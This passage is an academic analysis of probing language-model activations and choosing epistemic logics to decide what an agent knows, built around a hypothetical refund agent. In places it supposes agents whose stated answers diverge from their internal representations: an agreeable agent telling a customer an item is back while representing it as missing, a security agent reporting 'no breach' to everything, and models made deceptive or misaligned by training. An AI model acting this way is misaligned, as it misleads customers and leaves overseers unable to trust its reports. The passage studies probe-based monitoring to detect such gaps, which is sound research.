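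Finally, the model may encode the information but not use it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a linear classifier on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless clinical cases with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's written answers detected only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper describes this as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions. But AUROC, unlike a detection rate, doesn't depend on a threshold, so a model that ranked every case perfectly could still miss half the hazards if its threshold for raising an alarm was too high.

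*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) studied a probe that detects corrupted values in the text a model is working from. Replacing the corrupted value cut the share of cases in which the probe fired from 96–100% to 32–39%, but the model's accuracy did not rise in proportion. So the probe may not have been detecting the immediate cause of the wrong answers. However, changing the text changes many activations at once, and the paper leaves direct interventions on activations to future work.

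### Three interventions on the activations

For this test, the shop needs two transcripts that differ only in whether the record reads "returned" or "not returned". Let h be the activations at the last token before the refund call, and let d be the candidate truth direction, scaled to length 1. The shop changes h, lets the model continue, and measures the probability that it starts the issue_refund call.

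| Test | New activations | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | h + αd | Whether a push of size α along d can change the decision |
| Remove | h + (c − h·d)d | Whether the decision depends on differences along d |
| Swap | h + (h*·d − h·d)d | How much of the record's effect passes through d |

Here c is the average of h·d over many transcripts, and h* comes from the other transcript in the pair. With d = (1, 0), h = (2, 1) and c = 0.5, removal gives (0.5, 1). The second number stays the same because all three tests change activations only along d.

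If removal has no effect, the model may not use d, or it may also store the same information elsewhere. A swap is usually more informative than a shift because it moves the activations only as far as a real change in the record would. Suppose the model opens the call with probability 0.9 after "returned" and 0.1 after "not returned". If the swap raises the second probability from 0.1 to 0.7, then about three quarters of the record's effect (0.6 out of 0.8) passes through d at that point. Copying all of h*, as Marks and Tegmark did with "Toronto" and "Chicago", shows where the relevant information is but not which direction carries it.

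If d represents a belief about the parcel, the intervention should affect more than the refund. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. The model should then advise someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper instead. Pushing "The item was returned" towards false should make the refund agent ask for a tracking number, or say that the parcel is still on its way. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that this is harder to test than grammar, where changing a noun from plural to singular should change "are" to "is". The effect of a belief depends on the model's aims, so an honest model and a deceptive one would say different things after the same change.

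### Why a successful push is not enough

The best-documented example of steering a decision comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave Gemma 3 27B questions with four possible answers and the option to abstain. To find a direction for confidence, they took 25 questions the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence, and subtracted the second group's average activations from the first's. They then steered the model along this direction on 500 other questions. It abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

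They then estimated how much of this effect passed through confidence. Each unit of steering raised their confidence measure by about 0.11, and each unit of that measure changed the log-odds of abstaining by −5.15. The product, calculated from unrounded values, is −0.55, which is 67.1% of the total effect of −0.82.

This calculation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the confidence measure is very close to the outcome it is supposed to explain. The measure is the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the abstain option, relative to their values without steering. The model always picked its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option was the most probable. The steering direction came from the same difference in probabilities, so it might be a direction for choosing the fifth option (abstaining) rather than for confidence. Another of their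 experiments is more convincing. They measured GPT-4o's confidence before it had any option to abstain, and this predicted its later abstentions about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or any other predictor they tried.

The same ambiguity affects refunds. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that linear probes could detect whether a model was about to call a tool, and that steering could flip the decision. A push that triggers a refund may therefore change the decision to pay without changing the agent's belief about the parcel. If so, it should trigger refunds even for items that are plainly missing, and the agent's answer to "Where is the item?" should stay the same.

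Any large enough push will disturb the model, so the shop needs random directions for comparison. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models towards "unknown" and compared this with random directions that changed the models' predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. On questions where the models had been wrong and unsure, steering towards "unknown" raised the abstention rate by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, while random directions raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

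Steering can also fail when the model does use the information. In the earlier example with the customer's tone, pushing along the direction that logistic regression found would change the tone as well. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions of the form

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where Σ describes how activations vary within each class and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction adjusted for that variation, and a large λ gives the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe in this range shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did, for the same side effects. (For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well.) The shop should therefore run its interventions along the difference of means as well as along its probe's own direction.

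Even a successful shift shows only that the model can respond to d. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) combines probing with steering throughout a model's training, and notes that neither measurement alone identifies how the model normally gets from information to action. Removal and swapping come closer to identifying this because they start from differences that occur in ordinary runs.

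### A model that answers YES every time

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether a conclusion followed from the given premises in each of 1,200 logic problems. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half contained one edit that made them invalid. The model answered YES to all 1,200. A linear probe, tested on proof structures absent from its training data, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964.

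Some of this success did not depend on the premises. In a separate comparison, the probe scored 0.962 with the right premises, 0.817 with none and 0.828 with premises from another problem. An edited conclusion often sounds wrong by itself, particularly if the edit adds "not". When the edit only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, a probe without premises scored 0.592 and one with them scored 0.915. These cases are the best evidence that the model had checked the conclusion against the premises.

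The result of that check also reached the model's output scores. Before choosing a word, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for each candidate. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the logit for NO from the logit for YES to get a margin. The margin was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887, but it was always positive, so the model always chose YES. Subtracting one fixed number from every margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%. Villuri and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, and they describe their probes as correlational.

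In larger models, the probe had little to add:

| Model | Probe AUC | Margin AUC | Probe's advantage | Accuracy when limited to YES or NO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.964 | 0.887 | 0.076 | 50.0% |
| 4B | 0.989 | 0.979 | 0.010 | 92.3% |
| 8B | 0.989 | 0.980 | 0.008 | 94.3% |

(The advantages were calculated from unrounded figures.) The remaining advantage is small but may be real. On the 82 problems that the 4B model got wrong, a probe picked the right answer 63.4% of the time. The clinical model that missed over half the hazards may have had a similar problem with its threshold. Anyone who finds such a gap should therefore check the output probabilities before concluding that the model is hiding something.

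Does the 0.6B model know which conclusions follow? K doesn't help here, because logical omniscience credits the model with all 600 valid conclusions, whatever it answers. The answer should depend on the rule:

- For a permission, it does not know. A refund agent with this fault would pay all 1,200 customers, including 600 whose items were missing. The other 600 refunds would be correct, but the agent would have issued them whatever the record said.
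- For a duty, it does know, at least in the cases that the probe identifies. Suppose a security agent answers "no breach" to everything, although its activations distinguish real breaches from false alarms. Excusing its silence because its threshold was wrong would defeat the purpose of the duty.
- For secrecy, it also knows. Four examples in the prompt were enough to bring most of the information out, and an outsider could supply those.

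### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

A misplaced threshold cannot explain every gap between activations and output. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in a way that does not depend on one. For a question q and a function S that scores possible answers, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and compute

K(q) = number of pairs where S scores the correct answer higher ÷ number of pairs

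K here is a fraction, not the knowledge operator. Suppose "NYC" and "New York City" are both correct and there are three wrong answers, giving six pairs. If the only mistake is that "Boston" scores above "NYC", K(q) is 5/6. Adding the same amount to every score would not change K(q). A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some function that uses its activations gives a higher average K than every function that uses only its output probabilities, by a margin large enough to rule out chance.

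They tested three models on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. A linear classifier on the models' activations ranked answers better than any of the output-based scores they tried. Its average relative advantage was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

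This is good evidence of hidden knowledge, but it doesn't quite meet the definition, which requires beating every possible output-based score. The study compared only a few, and unlike the classifier, they weren't trained on labelled answers, so some of the classifier's advantage may come from the labels.

These facts come from the models' training, so the result matters most for secrecy. If a clinic asks its agent for a patient's name 1,000 times and never gets it, the agent may still hold the name. The chance of the agent saying it could still be as high as 0.3% per attempt, by the same arithmetic as for the refund probe's test set.

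### From one belief to many decisions

A belief should affect more than one decision. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this without looking at activations. They represent a model's belief about a yes-or-no question as a single number z between 0 and 1, and assume that the probability of acting rises with z:

logit P(act) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(x) = log(x ÷ (1 − x)). If α = −4 and β = 2, for example, the model is equally likely to act or not when z is about 0.88.

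Models made decisions in three areas: whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether to vote out a player in Werewolf (a game in which one player has a secret role), and which condition of a social science experiment deserved a follow-up. For each of 500 cases per area, a model gave three probability judgments and made 13 decisions. Smolin and Wilder fitted α and β on some of the cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the three judgments and used it to predict the decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments.

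For the most capable models, these predictions ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of outcomes correctly. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, and the wording affected those models more. Anyone maximising expected value should make the same decision whether they are told to act if the probability is above a third, told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet at two to one. But weaker models often needed a higher z to act when the choice was a bet.

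The belief also varied between runs of the same model. When two models each reasoned about the same case several times, differences in reasoning between runs accounted for about half the variation in their stated probabilities. This is another reason to read the probe just before the refund call.

The shop could use the probe's score as z and test whether it predicts the refund, the agent's reply to the customer and its decision to query the warehouse again. If it does, that would support calling the score a belief, but it would not show that the belief is true, because an agent that believed every customer would be very easy to predict even when customers' claims were false.

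A model's answers are sometimes a poor guide to what it will rely on. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested this with personas such as Darwin, who would have accepted claims now known to be false. Telling a model to play a character changed its answers but hardly changed the truth probe's scores. The paper then compared three kinds of further training: imitating a character's answers, a more thorough method called Open Character Training, and training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, that makes a model misbehave well beyond that topic (emergent misalignment). The figures are for Llama 3.3 70B.

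| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

On this scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. The first two rows use a character's beliefs, while the last uses harmful falsehoods, with the rise in score measured on those about historical atrocities. Despite these different claims, the probe scores and the models' behaviour both broadly indicate that imitation is shallow. The two match less well on single statements. Among the models trained by imitation, the correlation between a statement's probe score and whether the model defended it was only 0.21.

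Something similar may happen when a shop tells its agent to be trusting and agreeable. The agent might say "Your item is back with us" and issue the refund while its activations still represent the item as missing. The probe might expose this even though asking the agent would not.

### Ranking the evidence

These tests suggest four ranks of evidence for saying that an agent knows something, each adding to the one above it:

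| Rank | What the shop has to show | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decodable | A probe recovers the fact from the activations better than a classifier that sees only the text | The probe may fail on other cases |
| 2. Robust | The probe also passes the generalisation tests | The agent may ignore the information |
| 3. Causally used | Removing or swapping the information changes the action, and random directions do much less | The agent may use it for that action only |
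| 4. Predictive of action | The score predicts a range of decisions, including kinds not used to fit the prediction | The belief may be false |

For secrecy, the first rank is enough to count as a breach, because if any procedure can recover the patient's name from the agent's activations, a later prompt might too. If we waited for evidence that the agent uses the name, we would find the breach only once the name had leaked. However, a failed probe does not rule out a breach, as shown by the models that contained secrets the probes missed.

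A duty to report needs the second rank. The probe should work on unfamiliar logs, or it will miss the breaches that matter most. But the company should not require evidence that the agent uses the information. If the duty covered only information that the agent acts on, the agent's silence would be evidence that it did not know, and the agent could never break the rule. Stopping at the second rank means the probe will sometimes flag a breach that the agent has not worked out, but this is the less dangerous error for a duty.

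A permission needs the third rank. For example, "Refund only if you know the item was returned" requires refunds to depend on the evidence, and only an intervention can show that they do. A permission that covers many actions, such as "Tell customers only what you know", also needs the fourth rank, because the shop cannot run a separate intervention for each action. At either rank, the shop still has to check that the belief is true.

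If a shop only wants to avoid wrong refunds, it can reasonably use a robust probe to block calls with low scores, which would work even if the model ignores the record. By the earlier working rule, the probe then becomes part of the agent. This enlarged agent does use the information, and the specification should state that its rule applies to the model and probe together.

But the shop then depends entirely on the probe. Suppose 100 customers ask for refunds on missing items and the probe wrongly passes 1% of such requests. If the model tries to pay all 100, the shop can expect one wrong refund. If the model uses the record and tries to pay only five, the shop can expect 0.05 wrong refunds, provided the model and the probe make mistakes independently. They may not, since both depend on the same activations, so the shop should also count how often they fail together.

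## Choosing a logic for beliefs that are not closed under deduction

An agent that passes these tests on "The item was returned" may still hold beliefs that contradict each other. Suppose the shop puts several sentences to its probe just before the refund call, and the probe accepts three of them:

- p: "The item was returned."
- p → q: "If the item was returned, the customer is owed a refund."
- ¬q: "The customer is not owed a refund."

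The agent got p from the returns database and p → q from the refund policy. It got ¬q from a note a clerk wrote before the parcel arrived, and it has not connected the note with the other two beliefs.

Language models do make mistakes like this. In an example from *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), LLaMA-2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) introduces tests for such mistakes, generated automatically from databases of facts. For instance, a model that accepts "A Golden Retriever is a dog" should also accept "A Golden Retriever is a mammal". The shop could generate similar tests from its refund policy.

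Some contradictions come from the wording or the probe and not from the agent. The policy sentence may allow exceptions, as "mammals do not lay eggs" does, in which case the three sentences are compatible. The threshold may also be wrong. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, moving a truth probe from raw text to a chat format shifted its scores up or down but left its direction intact. If the scores rise and the shop keeps its old threshold, the probe may accept both a sentence and its negation while still ranking them correctly. (A threshold can even turn coherent scores into an inconsistent yes-set, as the lottery paradox shows.)

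### Why no accessibility relation fits

There are four combinations of truth values for p and q:

| World | p | p → q | ¬q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item back, refund owed | True | True | False |
| Item back, refund not owed | True | False | True |
| Item missing, refund owed | False | True | False |
| Item missing, refund not owed | False | True | True |

For K to hold of all three sentences, all three must be true in every accessible world. No row makes all three true, so no world can be accessible. But then K holds of every sentence, because there is no accessible world where it could be false. The agent would count as knowing both that the item was returned and that it wasn't.

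In a Kripke model, q is true in every world where p and p → q are both true. So if K p and K(p → q) hold, K q also holds, even if the probe rejects q. This is true for any accessibility relation. K can therefore match the set of sentences the probe accepts only if that set already contains everything that follows from it, including every logical truth, and no finite set does.

One response is to repair the set of beliefs. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* describes BeliefBank, a 2021 system that stores a model's answers and uses a solver to flip those that clash with the others. If p scores 0.94, p → q scores 0.91 and ¬q scores 0.85, a solver that minimizes the total score of the beliefs it rejects would reject ¬q. The repaired set is consistent, but the agent still accepts the clerk's note and may tell the customer that no refund is due. The repaired set describes the agent only if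 someone feeds it back to the model, as BeliefBank does by including relevant beliefs when it asks further questions.

Another response is to train the model to be more consistent. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) calls a model coherent if the statements it finds highly probable are compatible, and complete if it also finds their consequences highly probable. Its method has the model write out what a seed document implies and what contradicts it. This training could make lapses in closure rarer, but K requires closure without exceptions. The training also doesn't make the beliefs true. One of the paper's seeds is the false claim that country music originated in the United Kingdom, from which the model generates the statement that the UK is famous for country music.

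The remaining option is to change the logic. Here, E p means that the agent explicitly accepts p, and K keeps its usual meaning.

### Lists and awareness

The simplest logic attaches a list of sentences to each world:

E p is true at w if and only if p is on the list at w.

The list for the refund agent contains p, p → q and ¬q, and the model derives no further beliefs from them. The list describes the yes-set exactly but doesn't explain it. Halpern and Pucella point out in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that whoever uses such a model has to say where the list comes from. Because the shop can't use the model to infer one belief from another, it also has to query every sentence that its rule mentions.

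A list can hold any set of sentences, even one that a broken probe produced at random. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Donald Davidson's view that "beliefs" which fail to cohere with one another would not be beliefs. This view allows a few contradictions, but if half the yes-set contradicts the other half, the shop should doubt the probe before looking for a more tolerant logic.

Neighbourhood semantics is slightly stricter. It gives the agent a list of sets of worlds instead of a list of sentences, and the agent accepts p if the set of worlds where p is true is on the list. Since p, p → q and ¬q are true in different sets of worlds, the agent can accept all three without accepting q. However, if two sentences are true in the same worlds, the agent must accept both or neither. Rewording a sentence often changes a real probe's output, so this logic fits probes badly.

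Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed awareness structures in 1988, which combine a list with an accessibility relation:

E p is true at w if and only if p is on the awareness list at w and p is true at every v such that w R v.

If q is not on the list, the agent can accept p and p → q without accepting q. This suits an agent that has read the record and the policy but has never considered whether a refund is due.

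Adding ¬q is harder. Halpern and Pucella review a theorem that awareness structures can represent any finite set of sentences, even a contradictory one. But the proof uses a model with no accessible worlds, so the second half of the clause is always satisfied and the structure is just a list again. If even one world is accessible, every sentence the agent accepts must be true there, so the agent cannot accept p, p → q and ¬q together, because no world makes all three true.

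*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* raises a different objection, that implicit knowledge and awareness are not always enough for explicit knowledge. Suppose K p and K(p → q) are true, and the customer asks, "Am I owed a refund?" The question makes the agent aware of q, and K q is true because K is closed under implication. If they were always enough, E q would become true as soon as the customer asked, before the agent had put the record and the policy together.

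### Belief bases

The awareness approach still needs someone to supply R. Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, computes it from the agent's beliefs. The agent has a belief base, which is a set of sentences that need not be closed under deduction, and there are three clauses:

E p is true at w if and only if p is in the agent's base at w.

w R v if and only if every sentence in the agent's base at w is true at v.

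I p is true at w if and only if p is true at every v such that w R v.

I stands for implicit belief. The first attempt to build a relation from yes-sets used the same construction, but without a separate operator for the original set. The agent implicitly believes everything it explicitly believes, but not the other way round. If the base contains only p and p → q, then E q is false and I q is true.

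Lorini also restricts the possible worlds to a "context" that respects what all the agents take for granted. The shop could put its refund policy in the context, and the base would then need only p for I q to be true. A base can also include beliefs about other agents' beliefs. If a coordinator explicitly believes that the refund agent believes p, then the coordinator implicitly believes that the refund agent implicitly believes q, because both take the policy for granted.

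With ¬q from the clerk's note in the base, E still applies to exactly the three sentences, but no world is accessible, so the agent implicitly believes everything. Lorini's main results assume consistent models, which rule out such a base. Before using I, the shop therefore has to check the base for contradictions and decide what to do when it finds one. Even a consistent base can contain falsehoods, since this is a logic of belief and factivity fails.

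The advantage of this logic over awareness logic is that a readout can supply the base directly, whereas no readout can supply a ready-made R. It can't express anything that awareness logic can't, since Lorini shows how to translate it into awareness logic. It also avoids the word "aware", which Lorini considers ambiguous. For a language model, "aware" might mean that a sentence has appeared in the context, or that the model could evaluate it with enough tokens.

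### Impossible worlds

K treats agents as perfect reasoners because the laws of logic hold in every possible world. The impossible-worlds approach keeps the usual truth clause but adds worlds where they don't:

E p is true at w if and only if p is true at every accessible world, possible or impossible.

At an impossible world, a sentence is true if and only if it is on that world's list. A single accessible world whose list contains only p, p → q and ¬q represents the refund agent exactly, but this is equivalent to using the plain list. If a possible world is also accessible, the agent can accept only sentences that are true there. As with awareness, it then cannot accept all three sentences, because they cannot all be true at a possible world.

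Impossible worlds are more useful for modeling an agent that is unsure about something it could in principle work out. The earlier agent that read the number 8,633 but had not factored it seems to leave two possibilities open, one where the number is prime and one where it is composite. The number is composite, so the first world is impossible. Awareness structures can represent this agent only as not having considered the question or as unable to compute the answer. Halpern and Pucella, who use the example of an agent wondering whether a number is prime, regard impossible worlds as the more natural model of the agent's own view.

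They also prove that the two approaches differ once worlds have probabilities. In an awareness structure, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation always add up to 1. With impossible worlds they need not. Take a probe that gives "The item was returned" 0.9 and "The item was not returned" 0.7, and suppose we read these scores as probabilities. The following worlds produce them:

| World | Probability |
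|---|---|
| Only "was returned" is true | 0.3 |
| Only "was not returned" is true | 0.1 |
| Both are true | 0.6 |

The impossible world, where both sentences are true, has most of the probability. This describes the incoherence but does not justify it, so a shop would do better to retrain such a probe than to issue refunds based on its scores.

The practical difficulty is deciding which impossible worlds to include. Halpern and Pucella suggest generating them from an incomplete description of the situation. Suppose the shop's policy has one rule granting refunds on items returned within 30 days and another refusing refunds on sale items. The modeler lists every combination of "returned in time" and "sale item" and adds whatever the rules imply. For a sale item returned in time, a refund is both due and not due, so that world is impossible, but an agent that has not noticed the conflict may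 still consider the world possible. A simple test can then remove obviously impossible worlds, and a stronger test can remove more to represent an agent that has thought for longer.

### Algorithmic knowledge

Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi introduced algorithmic knowledge in 1994. It starts from an interpreted system, so K has its usual meaning, and gives the agent an algorithm A. The algorithm takes a sentence and a local state and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". Then

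X p is true at (r, m) if and only if A(p, L(r, m)) = "Yes".

Nothing else constrains X. For the refund agent, A can return "Yes" for p, p → q and ¬q, and "?" for q. Because X doesn't depend on the accessible worlds, the contradiction doesn't affect K.

The basic definition also doesn't connect X to K. The connection is soundness, which Halpern and Pucella define for both definite answers:

- If A(p, L(r, m)) = "Yes", then K p is true at (r, m).
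- If A(p, L(r, m)) = "No", then K p is false at (r, m).

The answer "?" carries no guarantee. An algorithm that returns "Yes" to all three sentences cannot be sound, because K is factive and the three cannot all be true. But an algorithm can be sound for one sentence and not another. The shop's refund rule involves only p, so a probe that is unreliable about what customers are owed may still be good enough for that rule.

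A probe fits this form. The local state is the agent's context or, almost equivalently, its activations. The algorithm A computes the probe's score for p from that state and returns "Yes" if the score reaches the threshold and "?" otherwise.

The procedure returns "?" for low scores because a "No" would claim that K p is false, and a low score may only mean that the probe missed something. The procedure is deterministic, as the definition requires. A decoder that samples its answers is not, but Halpern and Pucella handle randomized algorithms by treating the outcomes of the coin tosses as an extra input.

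Any sound algorithm also yields an awareness structure, with the sentences that get a "Yes" as the awareness list. The condition "on the list and true at every accessible world" then reduces to "on the list", because soundness guarantees that every listed sentence is true at every accessible world. An unsound probe's yes-set can also serve as the list, and the resulting operator is sound by definition because it requires K p as well as a "Yes". But the monitor would then need another way to establish K p, which is the task the shop wanted the probe to do.

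Since A can be any algorithm, X satisfies no interesting laws unless we restrict A. Pucella's *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* does this by splitting the algorithm into observations, which the agent can read off its local state, and rules for deriving further sentences from them. The shop could use probes for the observations and ordinary code for the rules. One rule might derive owed(order 17) from returned(order 17) and in_time(order 17). X is then closed under that rule and perhaps under no other. If the observations include p, p → q and ¬q, and the only rule derives q from p and p → q, the algorithm accepts both q and ¬q without accepting every sentence. The algorithm is sound only if its observations are true, and Pucella's framework allows them to be false.

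### Whose algorithm is a probe?

The algorithm in this framework is supposed to belong to the agent. Halpern and Pucella describe it as what an agent uses to compute what it knows. But the refund agent never runs the probe. The shop trained the probe and chose its threshold. It could also retrain the probe, which might change "X returned" from false to true without any change in the agent. The shop may also have used labels that the agent never had.

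The probe learned to read the warehouse code R7 from such labels. If R7 means "on the shelf" in every run, the item is back at every point where the agent has just read R7, so K returned is true and the probe's "Yes" is sound, although the agent has no idea what the code means. Similarly, a readout with a built-in table of prime factors would be sound when it answered "Yes" to "89 divides 8,633", whether or not the agent had factored the number. Soundness guarantees that the agent has the information, but not that the agent can do anything with it.

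Halpern and Pucella anticipate part of this problem. In one of their examples, a robot estimates its distance from a wall with an imprecise sensor. They warn that the robot's algorithm must not use the true distance except through the sensor reading, and they leave it to the modeller to ensure this. The refund probe appears to meet this requirement because its only input is the agent's state, but its weights contain the borrowed information.

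For R7, the shop can expose the borrowing by adding runs in which the warehouse uses the code for missing items. The agent's context is the same in both kinds of run, so K returned is now false after R7. The trained probe still outputs "Yes", so it is unsound. This method does not work for the table of factors, because 89 divides 8,633 in every possible run.

There are at least four ways to answer the question of ownership.

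**The algorithm belongs to the monitor.** The shop can treat the monitor as a second agent, with its own operators K_M and X_M. If the monitor's local state consists only of activations copied from the refund agent, then whenever the agent's state is the same at two points, so is the monitor's. The monitor cannot rule out anything that the agent can't, and therefore

K_M p → K p

If the probe is sound for the monitor, a "Yes" establishes K p for the agent. This approach correctly represents who runs the probe and is enough for a rule that uses "knows" in the information sense. The inference fails if the monitor also reads the warehouse scanner, because the monitor may then know things that the agent doesn't.

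The algorithm is a model of what the agent could compute. Security researchers routinely write such algorithms for adversaries whose actual algorithms they can't obtain. In *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, Halpern and Pucella (2012) use one for an eavesdropper who can take messages apart and decrypt them with keys she has, but cannot break encryption. They express secrecy as ¬X rather than ¬K because, under K in their model, she counts as knowing that she has a secret even when it is inside a message she can't decrypt.

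An algorithm that is too weak gives false reassurance. They show this with a contrived protocol in which an agent sends out its key one bit at a time. The standard eavesdropper's algorithm never assembles the bits, so X is false, although anyone who knew the protocol could read off the key. A clinic that relies on ¬X name therefore needs a readout at least as capable as any method that might reveal the name. Using labels the agent lacks can only make the readout stronger, which is harmless here but dangerous when a permission depends on X.

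**The algorithm copies something the agent does.** Like the probe, the model's later layers read its activations. If they rely on the probe's direction, the probe imitates part of the agent's own processing. The swap and removal tests provide evidence of this for the refund decision. For inferences, the shop can adapt an experiment by Schouten and colleagues, who moved a premise's representation along a truth direction to see whether the conclusion's representation moved along it too. If pushing "The item was returned" towards false also lowers the score for "The customer is owed a refund", the agent is probably connecting the two sentences itself. But the probe and the agent can still have different thresholds. For example, the small model ranked most conclusions correctly but still answered YES to every logic problem.

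Algorithm A belongs to the agent when it controls the action. A probe that can block refunds counts as part of the agent, as before, so the enlarged agent runs A. This makes A the agent's algorithm only by redefining the agent to include the probe, and it does not show what the model itself grasps.

Pucella remarks that knowledge algorithms arguably provide belief rather than knowledge, since they may return wrong answers. For a probe, even calling the result the agent's belief is premature without evidence that the agent uses what the probe finds. If the shop only wants to prevent wrong refunds, it doesn't need that evidence and can treat the algorithm as belonging to the monitor rather than the agent.

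### Matching the logic to the readout and the rule

| Readout | Requirement | Suitable logic | What the shop has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe for one sentence, read just before an action | Permission: refund only if the agent knows the item was returned | Algorithmic knowledge, alongside K | Soundness for that sentence, and intervention tests if the agent itself must use the information |
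| The strongest readout available | Secrecy: the agent must not know the patient's name | Algorithmic knowledge, with the rule written as ¬X | Reasons to think that no prompt could extract more than the readout does |
| Probes that return structured facts, such as returned(order 17) | Duty: act on whatever follows from the agent's beliefs and the policy | Belief bases, with the rule written in terms of I | A consistency check, and the policy in the context |
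| Probes for basic facts, followed by rules in code | Permission or duty that depends on a few known inferences | Deductive algorithmic knowledge | Sound observations and valid rules |
| A record of which sentences the agent has considered | Duty that applies only to matters the agent has considered | Awareness structures | An accessibility relation with at least one accessible world |
| Answers to a fixed set of questions | Audit: find contradictions in what the agent accepts | A plain list | A query for every sentence of interest |
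| Answers that leave open something the agent could work out | Any rule about an agent that has not finished reasoning | Impossible worlds | A procedure for generating the impossible worlds |

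## Turning a readout's score into a knowledge predicate

The formula "X returned" is true when the knowledge algorithm outputs "Yes", but a probe outputs a number. The shop therefore has to decide which scores count as "Yes", and that decision depends on what the score measures.

### What a score of 0.95 may mean

Suppose "The item was returned" scores 0.95 just before the refund call. This could stand for any of three quantities:

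- The agent's credence: the agent is 95% confident that the item is back.
- The probability of belief: someone who checks the agent from outside (the verifier) should be 95% confident that the agent believes the item is back.
- The probability of truth: the verifier should be 95% confident that the item is back.

These can differ widely in a single case.

| Situation | Agent's credence | Probability of belief | Probability of truth |
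|---|---|---|---|
| A trusting agent relies on a customer's word, and such customers are right 60% of the time | 0.95 | Nearly 1 | 0.60 |
| The agent trusts a record completely if it has opened it. The verifier is 95% sure that it has, and such records are right 80% of the time | 1 if it opened the record | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| The agent has read the code R7 without understanding it, and items with this code are on the shelf 95% of the time | None worth the name | Nearly 0 | 0.95 |

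A probe trained on checks of the shelf estimates the probability that a statement is true. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trains probes on whether a model's answer was correct, or on how often the model was correct in 50 attempts, and treats the confidence the model states in words as a separate quantity. To estimate the probability that the agent believes a statement, the shop would need labels for what the agent believes, perhaps from how it acts across many decisions.

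The agent's credence is the hardest to get, because nobody can look it up to label the data. Smolin and Wilder's method, which infers one number from many judgments and decisions, comes closest to measuring it. A probe's output can lie between 0 and 1 without being a credence.

### Knowing that something is probable

Fagin and Halpern (1994), in *Reasoning about knowledge and probability*, combined knowledge and probability in one logic. Tomović, Ognjanović and Doder (2019), in *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability*, extend it and restate its main definitions. At each world, the agent has an accessibility relation and also a probability measure over some set of worlds. Then

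P≥r p is true at w if and only if the worlds in that set where p is true have a total probability of at least r.

Kʳ p means K(P≥r p).

Kʳ p means that the agent knows the probability of p is at least r. In an example from Tomović and colleagues, the agent considers two scenarios possible, and p has probability 1/2 in one and 1/4 in the other, so the agent knows only that the probability is at least 1/4.

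The operator therefore depends on the worst accessible case. Suppose a refund agent can't tell whether it works for a shop whose "returned" records are right 98% of the time or one whose records are right 90% of the time, and the model assigns no probability to either. After reading "returned", the agent satisfies K⁰·⁹ returned but not K⁰·⁹⁵ returned, even if it works for the 98% shop.

In the most general version of the logic, K and P are independent, so an agent could know p and give it probability 0. A consistency condition prevents this by requiring the agent to assign probabilities only to worlds it considers possible. K p then implies that p has probability 1.

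P is the probability "according to the agent", so Kʳ should use the agent's credence. If the shop uses the probability of truth instead, then after reading R7 the agent counts as knowing that the item is probably back, even though it has no opinion about this. A shop that wants "knows" in the information sense may accept this. It can define P as the probability of p given the agent's local state, which is how Zamir and Moses define degree of belief. This probability is the same at all points the agent can't tell apart, so Kʳ p is true exactly when P≥r p is.

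Even then, a score of 0.95 does not establish K⁰·⁹⁵ returned. Suppose 1,000 cases score 0.95 and the item is back in 950 of them. In 500 cases the agent has read a warehouse scan, and the item is always back. In the other 500 it has read only a customer's claim, and the item is back in 450. The scores are right on average, but K⁰·⁹⁵ returned is true only in the cases with a scan, because in the others the probability given the agent's state is 0.90.

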